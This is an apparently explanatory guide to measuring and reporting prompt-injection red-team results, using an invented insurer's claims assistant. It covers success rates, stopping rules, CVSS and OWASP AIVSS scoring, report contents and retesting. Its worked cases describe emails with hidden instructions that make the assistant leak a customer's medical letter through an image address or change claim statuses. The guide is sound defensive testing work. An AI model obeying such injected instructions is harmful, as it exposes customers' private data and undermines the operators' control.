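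It is easy to make this mistake with the AgentDojo results above. Nasr and colleagues report 75% for GPT-5 Mini, which is the share of scenarios in which a search of up to 800 queries found a working attack. Hofer and colleagues report 4.7% for GPT-5, which is the share of single trials in which the attack succeeded. The two figures therefore measure different things, as well as covering different models. Hofer and colleagues also broke 30% of task pairs at least once, which is more comparable to the 75%, though the two attackers still differed in method and budget.

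Even identical tests can give misleading results if the judge makes different errors on each system. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each system correctly. On the first system, it detects 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it detects 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, which gives 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

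If the insurer measures a 12% success rate this year and 3% next year, it can attribute the drop to its new filter only if the testers used the same emails, number of attempts, success criterion and reset procedure both times, and nothing else in the system changed. If next year's testers write new emails, those emails may explain the drop.

A team can act on a single success, such as the leak of Brook's record, without making a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof" of this kind, and a low success rate would not weaken that proof.

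### What fixed test sets are good for

A fixed set of attacks is still useful because it is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it is the best way to notice that something has become worse. At the earlier price of 12 cents per trial, running 40 known attacks 10 times each costs the insurer $48. The insurer can do this whenever the provider updates the model or a developer edits the system prompt.

The results for individual attacks matter more here than the total. Suppose a normal run has 8 successes in 400 trials, and after an update one attack goes from 0 of 10 to 9 of 10. The overall rate rises only from 2% to about 4%, which could easily be due to chance, even though the change in that one attack almost certainly isn't.

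Rerunning a fixed set of attacks can show whether one model resists those attacks better than another. In the competition's rerun of 2,679 attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison slightly favours the newer model, because some of the attacks were chosen because they had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers took at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 were chosen this way. Even if all 369 had worked again, the older model's rate on the rest would be about 36%, so the improvement is real for these attacks.

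The choice of attacks still limits what a low success rate shows. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Claude Opus 4.5. A test using only those attacks would have given Claude Opus 4.5 a perfect score, although participants broke it in 13 scenarios. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time against each of the other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern. The insurer should therefore prefer attacks that have worked against strong models.

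A fixed set of attacks also becomes a less reliable test over time, because developers can train a model on published attacks, and it may then resist those without resisting new ones. Gray Swan keeps most of its attacks private for this reason and plans a new competition every quarter. The insurer can similarly keep its best attacks out of public reports and add new ones after each test.

Jannawar's University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), compares fixed and evolving attacks. Jannawar collected 279 prompts and ran them against three small test applications. The prompts succeeded or possibly succeeded in 39.8% of cases against a basic chatbot, 13.6% against one with a stricter system prompt and 20.1% against one with retrieval. An automated search that repeatedly rewrote its most promising prompts then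 reached its success threshold on all three applications within three to five rounds. Jannawar concludes that a fixed prompt library is "necessary but ultimately bounded".

Jannawar's conclusion agrees with stronger studies, but the thesis adds little support for it. Jannawar ran the search once per application, built both the applications and the tool, and scored the search mainly by keywords and answer length. Jannawar also claims that the search succeeded where the whole library had failed, but the results show 34 clear successes for the library against the stricter chatbot. A section comparing the tool with manual penetration testing mostly describes what Jannawar expected to find.

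Jannawar's thesis still has one useful suggestion, which is to run a small fixed set of tests before any repairs, as a baseline for the same tests afterwards.

### Dividing a limited test

Suppose the invented insurer can pay for 10 days of an expert's time and 2,000 trials. The trials cost only about $240, so the expert's time is the scarce resource. One sensible division would be:

| Work | Expert days | Trials | Purpose |
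|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 40 attacks, 10 runs each | 0.5 | 400 | Catch known problems and set a baseline |
| Automated adaptive search | 1 | 800 | Try many rewordings at each trust boundary |
| Adaptive work by the expert | 6.5 | 500 | Find new attack paths and combine weaknesses |
| Fresh trials of the best attacks | 2 | 300 | Confirm the paths and measure their rates |

The fixed set comes first because it is quick and its partial successes give the expert leads to follow. The expert then spends most of their time looking for problems that the fixed set cannot reveal, such as text from a garage being able to reach the search tool.

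The insurer should also put some of its testing effort into automated search. In 29 scenarios where Nasr and colleagues could compare the two, human participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. But the human figure combines the efforts of up to several hundred people. Three participants attempted every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. The insurer is hiring only one or two people, so it shouldn't assume that they will find everything the search finds.

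*AutoPI* argues that a good red-teaming method should find substantially different attacks rather than many copies of one. For the insurer, this means reserving some trials for every trust boundary, even after one email has been very successful. Otherwise the search may use all its trials refining that email.

How the insurer divides its testing time should depend on what has changed. After a small edit to the system prompt, it might spend almost all the time on the fixed set and an hour or two on new attacks. When it gives the assistant a new tool, the old attacks cover little of the new risk, so the expert should get nearly all the time. The insurer then adds every new confirmed attack to the fixed set for the next test.

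### When to stop searching

The published evidence gives no universal stopping point. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. In the competition, however, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, and Dziemian says there was no sign of a plateau.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the competition counted every successful attack, including ones that differed by only a few words. One template accounted for 63 successful entries across 21 scenarios in the rerun set. Attackers can therefore keep succeeding by reusing old ideas, so testers deciding whether to continue should count new attack paths rather than total successes.

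A query limit that suits a weak system may also be too low for a strong one. Half of the successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence needed no more than 13 queries. The median against GPT-5 Mini with one of the defences was 110, so a limit of 100 would have missed more than half of the attacks that the search eventually found. Jannawar's tool makes at most 60 attempts by default and stops after three rounds without improvement. Jannawar says this may be too early, because some searches ended just below the success threshold.

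When testers have found several paths, a simple calculation can help. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next success uses a new path ≈ paths seen exactly once / all successes

Suppose the insurer's testers have had 12 successes through five paths, and three of those paths appeared only once. The chance that the next success reveals a new path is about 3/12, or 25%, which is a good reason to keep testing. Deliberate repeats of a known attack don't belong in the count, because they would lower the estimate without exploring anything new. The estimate also assumes the testers keep searching in the same way, so it can't account for a completely new idea.

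If 300 independent trials from a fixed mix of attacks all fail, the true success rate for that mix is probably below 1%. An expert's failures do not support a similar limit if the expert changes the attack after each one, because those attempts are not a sample of what another attacker would try.

The insurer's testers therefore write their stopping rule into the plan before they start. They stop attacking a boundary through the model once a direct test shows that the software behind it lacks a check, since the insurer has to repair that anyway. Every other important boundary gets at least 200 automated attempts and one day of expert testing. The testers move on when two half-days in a row produce no new path and no attack that gets further along the processing chain than before.

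Before the team stops testing the boundary that worries the insurer most, they ask a second tester to spend half a day on it without seeing the first tester's notes. The competition results suggest that another person's ideas may help more than extra hours from the same person. If the budget runs out before the testers reach their stopping point, they record that as the reason for stopping, because an unfinished search is weaker evidence than one that continued until it stopped producing new results.

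## Rating severity, reporting and retesting after a fix

The testers at the fictional insurer now have a list of findings, and the insurer has to decide what to fix first. It can't decide by success rates alone, because an email that makes the assistant misspell a name nine times out of ten matters less than one that makes it send out a medical letter one time in a hundred.

### What goes into a rating

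Allahbakhsh and colleagues want severity to reflect both probability and consequence. They consider severity scoring for AI systems an unsolved problem and list factors a good method should consider, including the attacker's capability, how reliably the attack works, how much authority the model has, whether the action is reversible, and which other controls limit the harm. They don't say how to weigh these factors.

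It makes sense for testers to assess the consequence first, because it limits how serious a finding can be. They then work out who can reach the weakness and how many attempts that person could realistically make. The measured success rate comes last, because its meaning depends on the number of attempts.

These are four of the invented insurer's findings. In one, an email makes the assistant mark a claim as "waiting for documents", which delays payment until a handler changes the status back. This violates none of the insurer's three objectives, but the insurer wants it rated because delays cost money.

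| Finding | Harm | Attacker's access and attempts | Measured frequency | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record search returns any customer's record | Private data leaks and nobody can recall it | Any correspondent, with several emails | Every direct request, and 21 of 300 trials of the full attack | Critical |
| An email sends out a customer's medical letter | The same | A garage involved in the claim, with several emails | 46 of 50 trials of the best email | Critical |
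| An email marks a claim as "waiting for documents" | A delay that a handler can reverse | Any correspondent, with several emails | 25 of 50 trials | Medium |
| An email makes the model request an approval | None, because the update tool refuses | Any correspondent, with several emails | 3 of 5 requests, but no approvals | Low |

The first two findings get the same rating, although their measured rates are 7% and 92%, because in both cases a few emails may be enough to cause irreversible harm. The approval request happens often but gets a low rating, in line with the view of Allahbakhsh and colleagues that frequent misbehaviour is less severe when a later control reliably stops it.

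Testers have to follow an attack path to its end before they can rate its severity. Bugcrowd, a security testing company, describes a test of a chat assistant that could fetch web pages. The finding started as "just" prompt injection, but nothing restricted which addresses the fetching tool could contact, and the attack eventually exposed the tested company's cloud credentials. A tester who had stopped at the assistant's first odd answer would have rated the finding far too low.

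### How CVSS 4.0 treats an unreliable attack

Many companies rank their software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In the current version, 4.0, the score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, what privileges the attacker needs, whether a user has to do anything, and how much damage follows. This version has no field for a measured success rate.

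Two of its metrics, Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements, come close. According to Sysdig, a cloud security company, Attack Complexity covers the steps an attacker must take to get past existing security measures. Attack Requirements covers conditions that must hold when the attack runs, such as a race condition, where the attacker must act at exactly the right moment. Checkmarx's *CVSS v4.0* gives the example of a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote servers. Exploiting the flaw requires winning a race, so Checkmarx marks Attack Requirements as "Present".

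An injection that depends on the model's random sampling resembles such a race, so "Present" seems the natural choice for it. But each metric has only two values, so an attack that works 1% of the time gets the same score as one that works 92% of the time, if everything else is equal.

CVSS 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, which add information without changing the score. Rapid7 (2023) lists one called Automatable, which records whether an attacker could automate the attack on a large scale. That helps in estimating the number of attempts. Another, Recovery, records whether a system can resume service after an attack, and one of its values is "Irrecoverable". The insurer's assistant would keep running after leaking a medical letter, so Recovery does not measure the harm to the victim, which matters most here.

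### How OWASP's scoring system treats it

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds to the CVSS score when an application has features that could make a flaw more dangerous. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. It is designed for agents, AI applications that plan and act through tools, and uses this formula:

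AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include the agent's autonomy, its tools, its memory and how much its behaviour varies. *T* depends on whether anyone has shown that the attack works, and defaults to 0.97. *M* is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

Suppose the medical letter finding has a CVSS score of 7.0 and the invented assistant's factors add up to 5. With no effective defence, the result is 7.0 + 3.0 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 8.5. The calculation doesn't use the measured 92%, so a measured 1% would also give 8.5. If the assistant behaved identically every time, its score for variation would fall from 1 to 0 and the result would be 8.2, so an assistant that always obeyed the garage's email would score slightly lower than one that obeyed it occasionally.

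This is awkward in one of OWASP's own examples, where the same unpredictability lowers one part of the score and raises another. An attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal through conversation. OWASP rates the attack's complexity as high, partly because it takes trial and error, and this helps keep the CVSS score down to 2.1. OWASP then counts the assistant's variable responses as a full risk factor, which accounts for about 0.8 points of the final score of 7.1.

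A measured rate can still affect the score indirectly, if the assessor concludes from a retest that a defence is strong. In the insurer's example, that would reduce the score from 8.5 to 5.7. But OWASP describes its lowest value for *M* as provisional and not yet tested against real deployments. It also warns against averaging scores or treating small differences within a severity band as meaningful. The insurer can use the band to fit the finding into its existing repair process, but should report the trial counts beside it.

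### The dispute over frequency

usd AG, which sells repeated measurements of this kind, says they make risks comparable and help companies set priorities. Capitella regards a large fall in the attack success rate after a repair as a sign that the repair is effective. On this view, a finding should move down the list if a new filter cuts its success rate from 50% to 1%.

Simon Willison disagrees, arguing that a defence that stops 99% of attacks has failed because attackers retry until something gets through. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, also highlighted a study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated most published defences. Retrying may take no skill. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports on a public challenge run by the security company Pangea, which drew nearly 330,000 attempts. About one in ten got past basic safeguards,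 and failed attempts could succeed later with identical content.

Capitella also assumes that attackers with enough time and access will get past filters. The two sides still disagree about whether a lower rate makes a finding less urgent, and the answer depends largely on whether anyone can undo the harm.

Suppose fraudsters send the email that marks a claim as "waiting for documents" 200 times a month, and each success takes five minutes of a handler's time. Handlers lose more than eight hours a month at a success rate of 50%, but only ten minutes at 1%. Attackers can retry as much as they like, but each success does little damage and a handler can repair it. The filter has therefore solved most of the problem, and the insurer is right to rank this finding by frequency. This holds only as long as someone notices the wrong status, so the insurer needs an alert or a daily list of changed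 claims.

The medical letter is different because one success is enough. If a garage can make 100 independent attempts, a 1% success rate still gives it a 63% chance of obtaining the letter:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Willison's argument applies here. With the filter in place, an attacker needs more attempts, but a patient one is still more likely than not to get the customer's letter. The finding should not move down the list just because its rate is now 1%.

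How often an attack succeeds matters even for irreversible harm when the attacker gets only one chance, or when the insurer has to decide whether handlers may keep using summaries until the flaw is fixed.

Retrying does not always work, either. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and extract a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, which surprised Willison. If the defence had let through 1% of attempts, about 60 would have succeeded.

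That result is impressive, but it covers only one assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.6, with one secret. In Anthropic's own tests, attacks on the same model through a graphical interface worked far more often. The challenge also cost Irarrázaval $500 in model usage, and Google suspended an account because so many emails arrived. If an insurer's claims mailbox went offline for the same reason, that would be a separate security problem.

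### The evidence a report needs

A developer who reads that "the model was fooled" can't tell what to repair. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject such wording and set out nine minimum elements for a finding:

| Element | What the report states | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who the attacker is and what they can reach | Nobody can judge whether the attack is realistic |
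| Operational objective | The rule the system must keep | Any odd answer could count as a finding |
| Influence surface | The input, document or tool the attacker uses | Developers may protect the chat when the attack came by email |
| Adversarial scenario | The attacker's steps, in order | Nobody can repeat the attack |
| Induced behaviour | What the model wrote, recommended or requested | The model's part in the failure stays unclear |
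| Objective violation | How that behaviour led to a broken rule | A near miss may look like a breach |
| Reproducibility evidence | Trials, successes, versions and settings | A retest has nothing to compare with |
| Operational impact | The harm to data, service, safety or people's decisions | The rating has no basis |
| Remediation guidance | Which control to change | Developers may block one wording and leave the path open |

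If the attack uses a tool, they also want the report to include the tool's permissions, call log and authorisation checks. If a person makes the final decision, the report should describe how the model's output influenced them. For example, if a claim summary was misleading, the testers would save both the model's text and the screen the handler saw.

Many people may read the main report, so it should not include the complete attack email. The testers can give the email separately, along with the saved trials, to the developers who need it.

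### A model entry

This is how the testers might report the medical letter finding. The insurer, the versions and all the results are invented.

> **Finding 2: A garage can obtain a customer's medical letter by email. Rating: critical.** *Narrative.* A garage without an account emails the insurer about a claim and hides an instruction in the text. When a handler opens a new summary, the model puts details from the customer's medical letter into an image address. The handler's browser requests the image, which sends the details to the garage's server. This violates the rule that summaries never contact outside servers. *Conditions.* Testers used assistant version 3.2 and system prompt version 14 with the production model and settings. The letter was in the prompt, and testers restored the claim file before each trial. *Counts and interval.* The best email succeeded in 46 of 50 fresh trials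 (92%, 95% Wilson interval 81% to 97%). A harmless version succeeded in 0 of 50. In the first round, 3 of 20 emails worked at least once. *Cause.* The summary page displays outside images, and the browser's security policy allows them from any address. *Remedy.* The testers recommend that the insurer stop displaying images in summaries, block outside content in the browser's security policy, and test both changes directly, without the model. A new system prompt or email filter may reduce the risk until then but does not close this finding. *Not tested.* Testers did not check for leaks through drafted replies.

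The entry includes the first-round result, in which most of the testers' emails failed, because leaving it out would make the attack look easier to invent than it was. Without the last line, a developer who closes the browser route might assume that the letter is safe everywhere.

### Remedies that close a path and remedies that lower its frequency

Some fixes, such as the permission check on the record search, work regardless of what the model writes. Others are meant to improve how the model or a filter responds, and these usually lower the attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. How testers verify a fix depends on which kind it is.

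| Remedy | Effect | How to verify it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the record search to the open claim's customer | Closes the path to other customers' records | Send forbidden requests directly, from each test account and by every route | A new route may lack the check |
| Block outside content in summaries | Closes the automatic route out through the browser | Put test images and other outside content into a stored summary and open it | A permitted site may forward the request |
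| Reword the system prompt | Lowers the success rate | Repeat old and new attacks many times | A reworded email or a new model may undo the gain |
| Filter incoming emails | Lowers the success rate | Repeat old and new attacks, and count the ordinary emails it blocks | The attacker can reword the email |
| Suspend senders after suspicious emails | Limits the number of attempts | Send several attacks and check when the suspension starts | The attacker can use a new address |

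Capitella recommends the last of these and compares it to locking an account after too many wrong passwords. It works best in the chat, where customers have to log in. It works less well over email, because attackers can easily get new addresses, and one who forges a customer's address might get that customer suspended.

To test a closed path, the testers try many routes to the same record, as they did with the original search flaw, instead of repeating one request many times. If the system returns even one record to the wrong user, the repair has failed.

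To retest the image repair, the testers first put a test image directly into a stored summary and open the page. Then they run the original attack email another 50 times. In this invented retest, 45 of the 50 summaries still contain the letter's details in an image address, but the outside server receives no requests. The repair works, although the model is as easy to manipulate as before. The testers record that weakness separately because it could become dangerous again if the insurer gave the assistant another way to send data.

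Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend controls at several layers, so that nobody mistakes a narrow fix for a real reduction in risk. The layers are not equally reliable, however, and a filter should supplement a permission check rather than replace it. When a finding's score comes mainly from the agent's own features, OWASP advises the owner to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the underlying flaw will achieve little.

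### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the insurer needs two weeks to rebuild its summary page and installs an email filter in the meantime. The testers send the original attack email through the filter 50 times, and the attack never succeeds. For this email, that is a large improvement over 46 successes in 50 trials, but it doesn't show that the success rate is zero.

After *n* independent trials without a success, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is:

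upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the rate at which a run of *n* failures would happen 5% of the time. For 50 trials, it is 5.8%. The Wilson interval used for the earlier results would extend to 7.1% because it allows for error in both directions, whereas a retest only has to rule out rates that are too high.

To get the bound below 1%, the testers need 299 clean trials. The last column of this table shows what an attacker could achieve with 100 independent attempts if the true rate were as high as the bound:

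| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

At 12 cents a trial, 299 trials cost about $36, so cost is little reason to stop at 50. But even 299 clean trials are consistent with a success rate high enough that a garage that kept trying would probably get the letter. Bringing the last column below 5% would take about 5,840 clean trials, and the result would cover only the attacks tested. If the harm can't be undone, the money is much better spent on closing the path than on trying to prove that a filter almost never fails.

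The testers have to choose the number of trials before they start. If they kept going until they had 299 failed attacks in a row, they would eventually get them even against a weak filter. Even a filter that lets through only one attack in 1,000 has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 trials, so a good filter could fail this strict test. If that happens, the testers can calculate a new bound from all the trials, but they can't discard the success and start again. They would need 473 trials with only one success to get the bound below 1%, and they should plan that larger test in advance if they want to allow for one success.

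An attack can also fail in a retest for reasons unrelated to the fix. The garage's email may no longer enter the prompt because someone added newer letters to the claim file, or the provider may have changed the model. The testers therefore run the old version of the assistant alongside the repaired one, in random order. If the attack still works about nine times out of ten on the old version and never on the new one, the filter is the likely cause. If the attack now fails on both, the testers can't tell from the retest whether the filter works.

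### New attacks and ordinary work

As the limits of fixed test sets suggest, a retest needs new variants as well as the original attack. Repeating the original attack shows whether the reported problem has become less frequent. However, a filter can pass 299 trials because it recognises a phrase in the old email, and attackers will try other emails once that one stops working.

The testers read how the insurer's filter works, write 20 new emails, and run each one ten times, then revise the most promising ones. Suppose the old email fails in all 299 trials, but a new one with no obvious instruction works in 6 of 10. The finding stays open, and the report gives the two results separately because a combined rate of 1.9% would hide the new attack.

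New variants are also useful after a path-closing repair. Rewording the email is of little use once the page can't load outside images, so testers try other kinds of outside content, older versions of the summary page and the handlers' mobile view, if there is one.

The retest also has to cover normal use. The testers send 300 ordinary emails through the filter, including some that might look suspicious, such as a garage correcting its own invoice or asking the insurer to ignore an earlier message. If the filter wrongly blocks nine, the false positive rate is 3%, with a Wilson interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. An insurer that gets 1,000 such emails a day would then have roughly 16 to 56 delayed messages a day.

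A permission check can also break normal work. After the search is repaired, the testers confirm that handlers can still open their customers' records and link a second customer when two of the insurer's customers have collided. If the repair blocks these tasks, developers may be tempted to add an exception, which would need its own test.

### When to test again

A successful retest applies only to the version of the system the testers examined. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want companies to repeat relevant attacks before releasing changes to the model, prompts, search index, tool permissions or policies. OWASP also calls for retesting when a system gains new memory stores or outside connections and when significant new attack techniques appear, and for regular reviews even if nothing obvious has changed.

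| Change | What may be different | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The response to the same text | Old attacks with the full number of trials, then new variants |
| System prompt or filter | The success rate, and how well ordinary work goes | Old attacks and ordinary tasks |
| Documents or search settings | Which text enters the prompt | Access rights, then attacks through retrieved content |
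| Tools or permissions | What a manipulated model can do | Direct requests to the tools, then new attack paths |

The insurer may not notice every change, because a provider can update a hosted model. Running the best known attack 50 times each week helps. Each weekly test costs $6 and has a 92% chance of detecting a rise in the attack's success rate from zero to 5%. The test has only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise to 1%, so it can't replace a full retest after a known change.

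OWASP also recommends looking at how changes interact. The email that makes the model request an approval has a low rating only because the update tool blocks approvals without a handler's confirmation. Suppose the insurer later speeds up small claims by letting the assistant approve anything under $200 without confirmation. The same attack would now get a claim paid, even though the model, the prompt and the garage's email haven't changed. The developers who change the confirmation check may not know about the old finding, so the report should name the check as the reason for the low rating and require a retest if anyone changes it.
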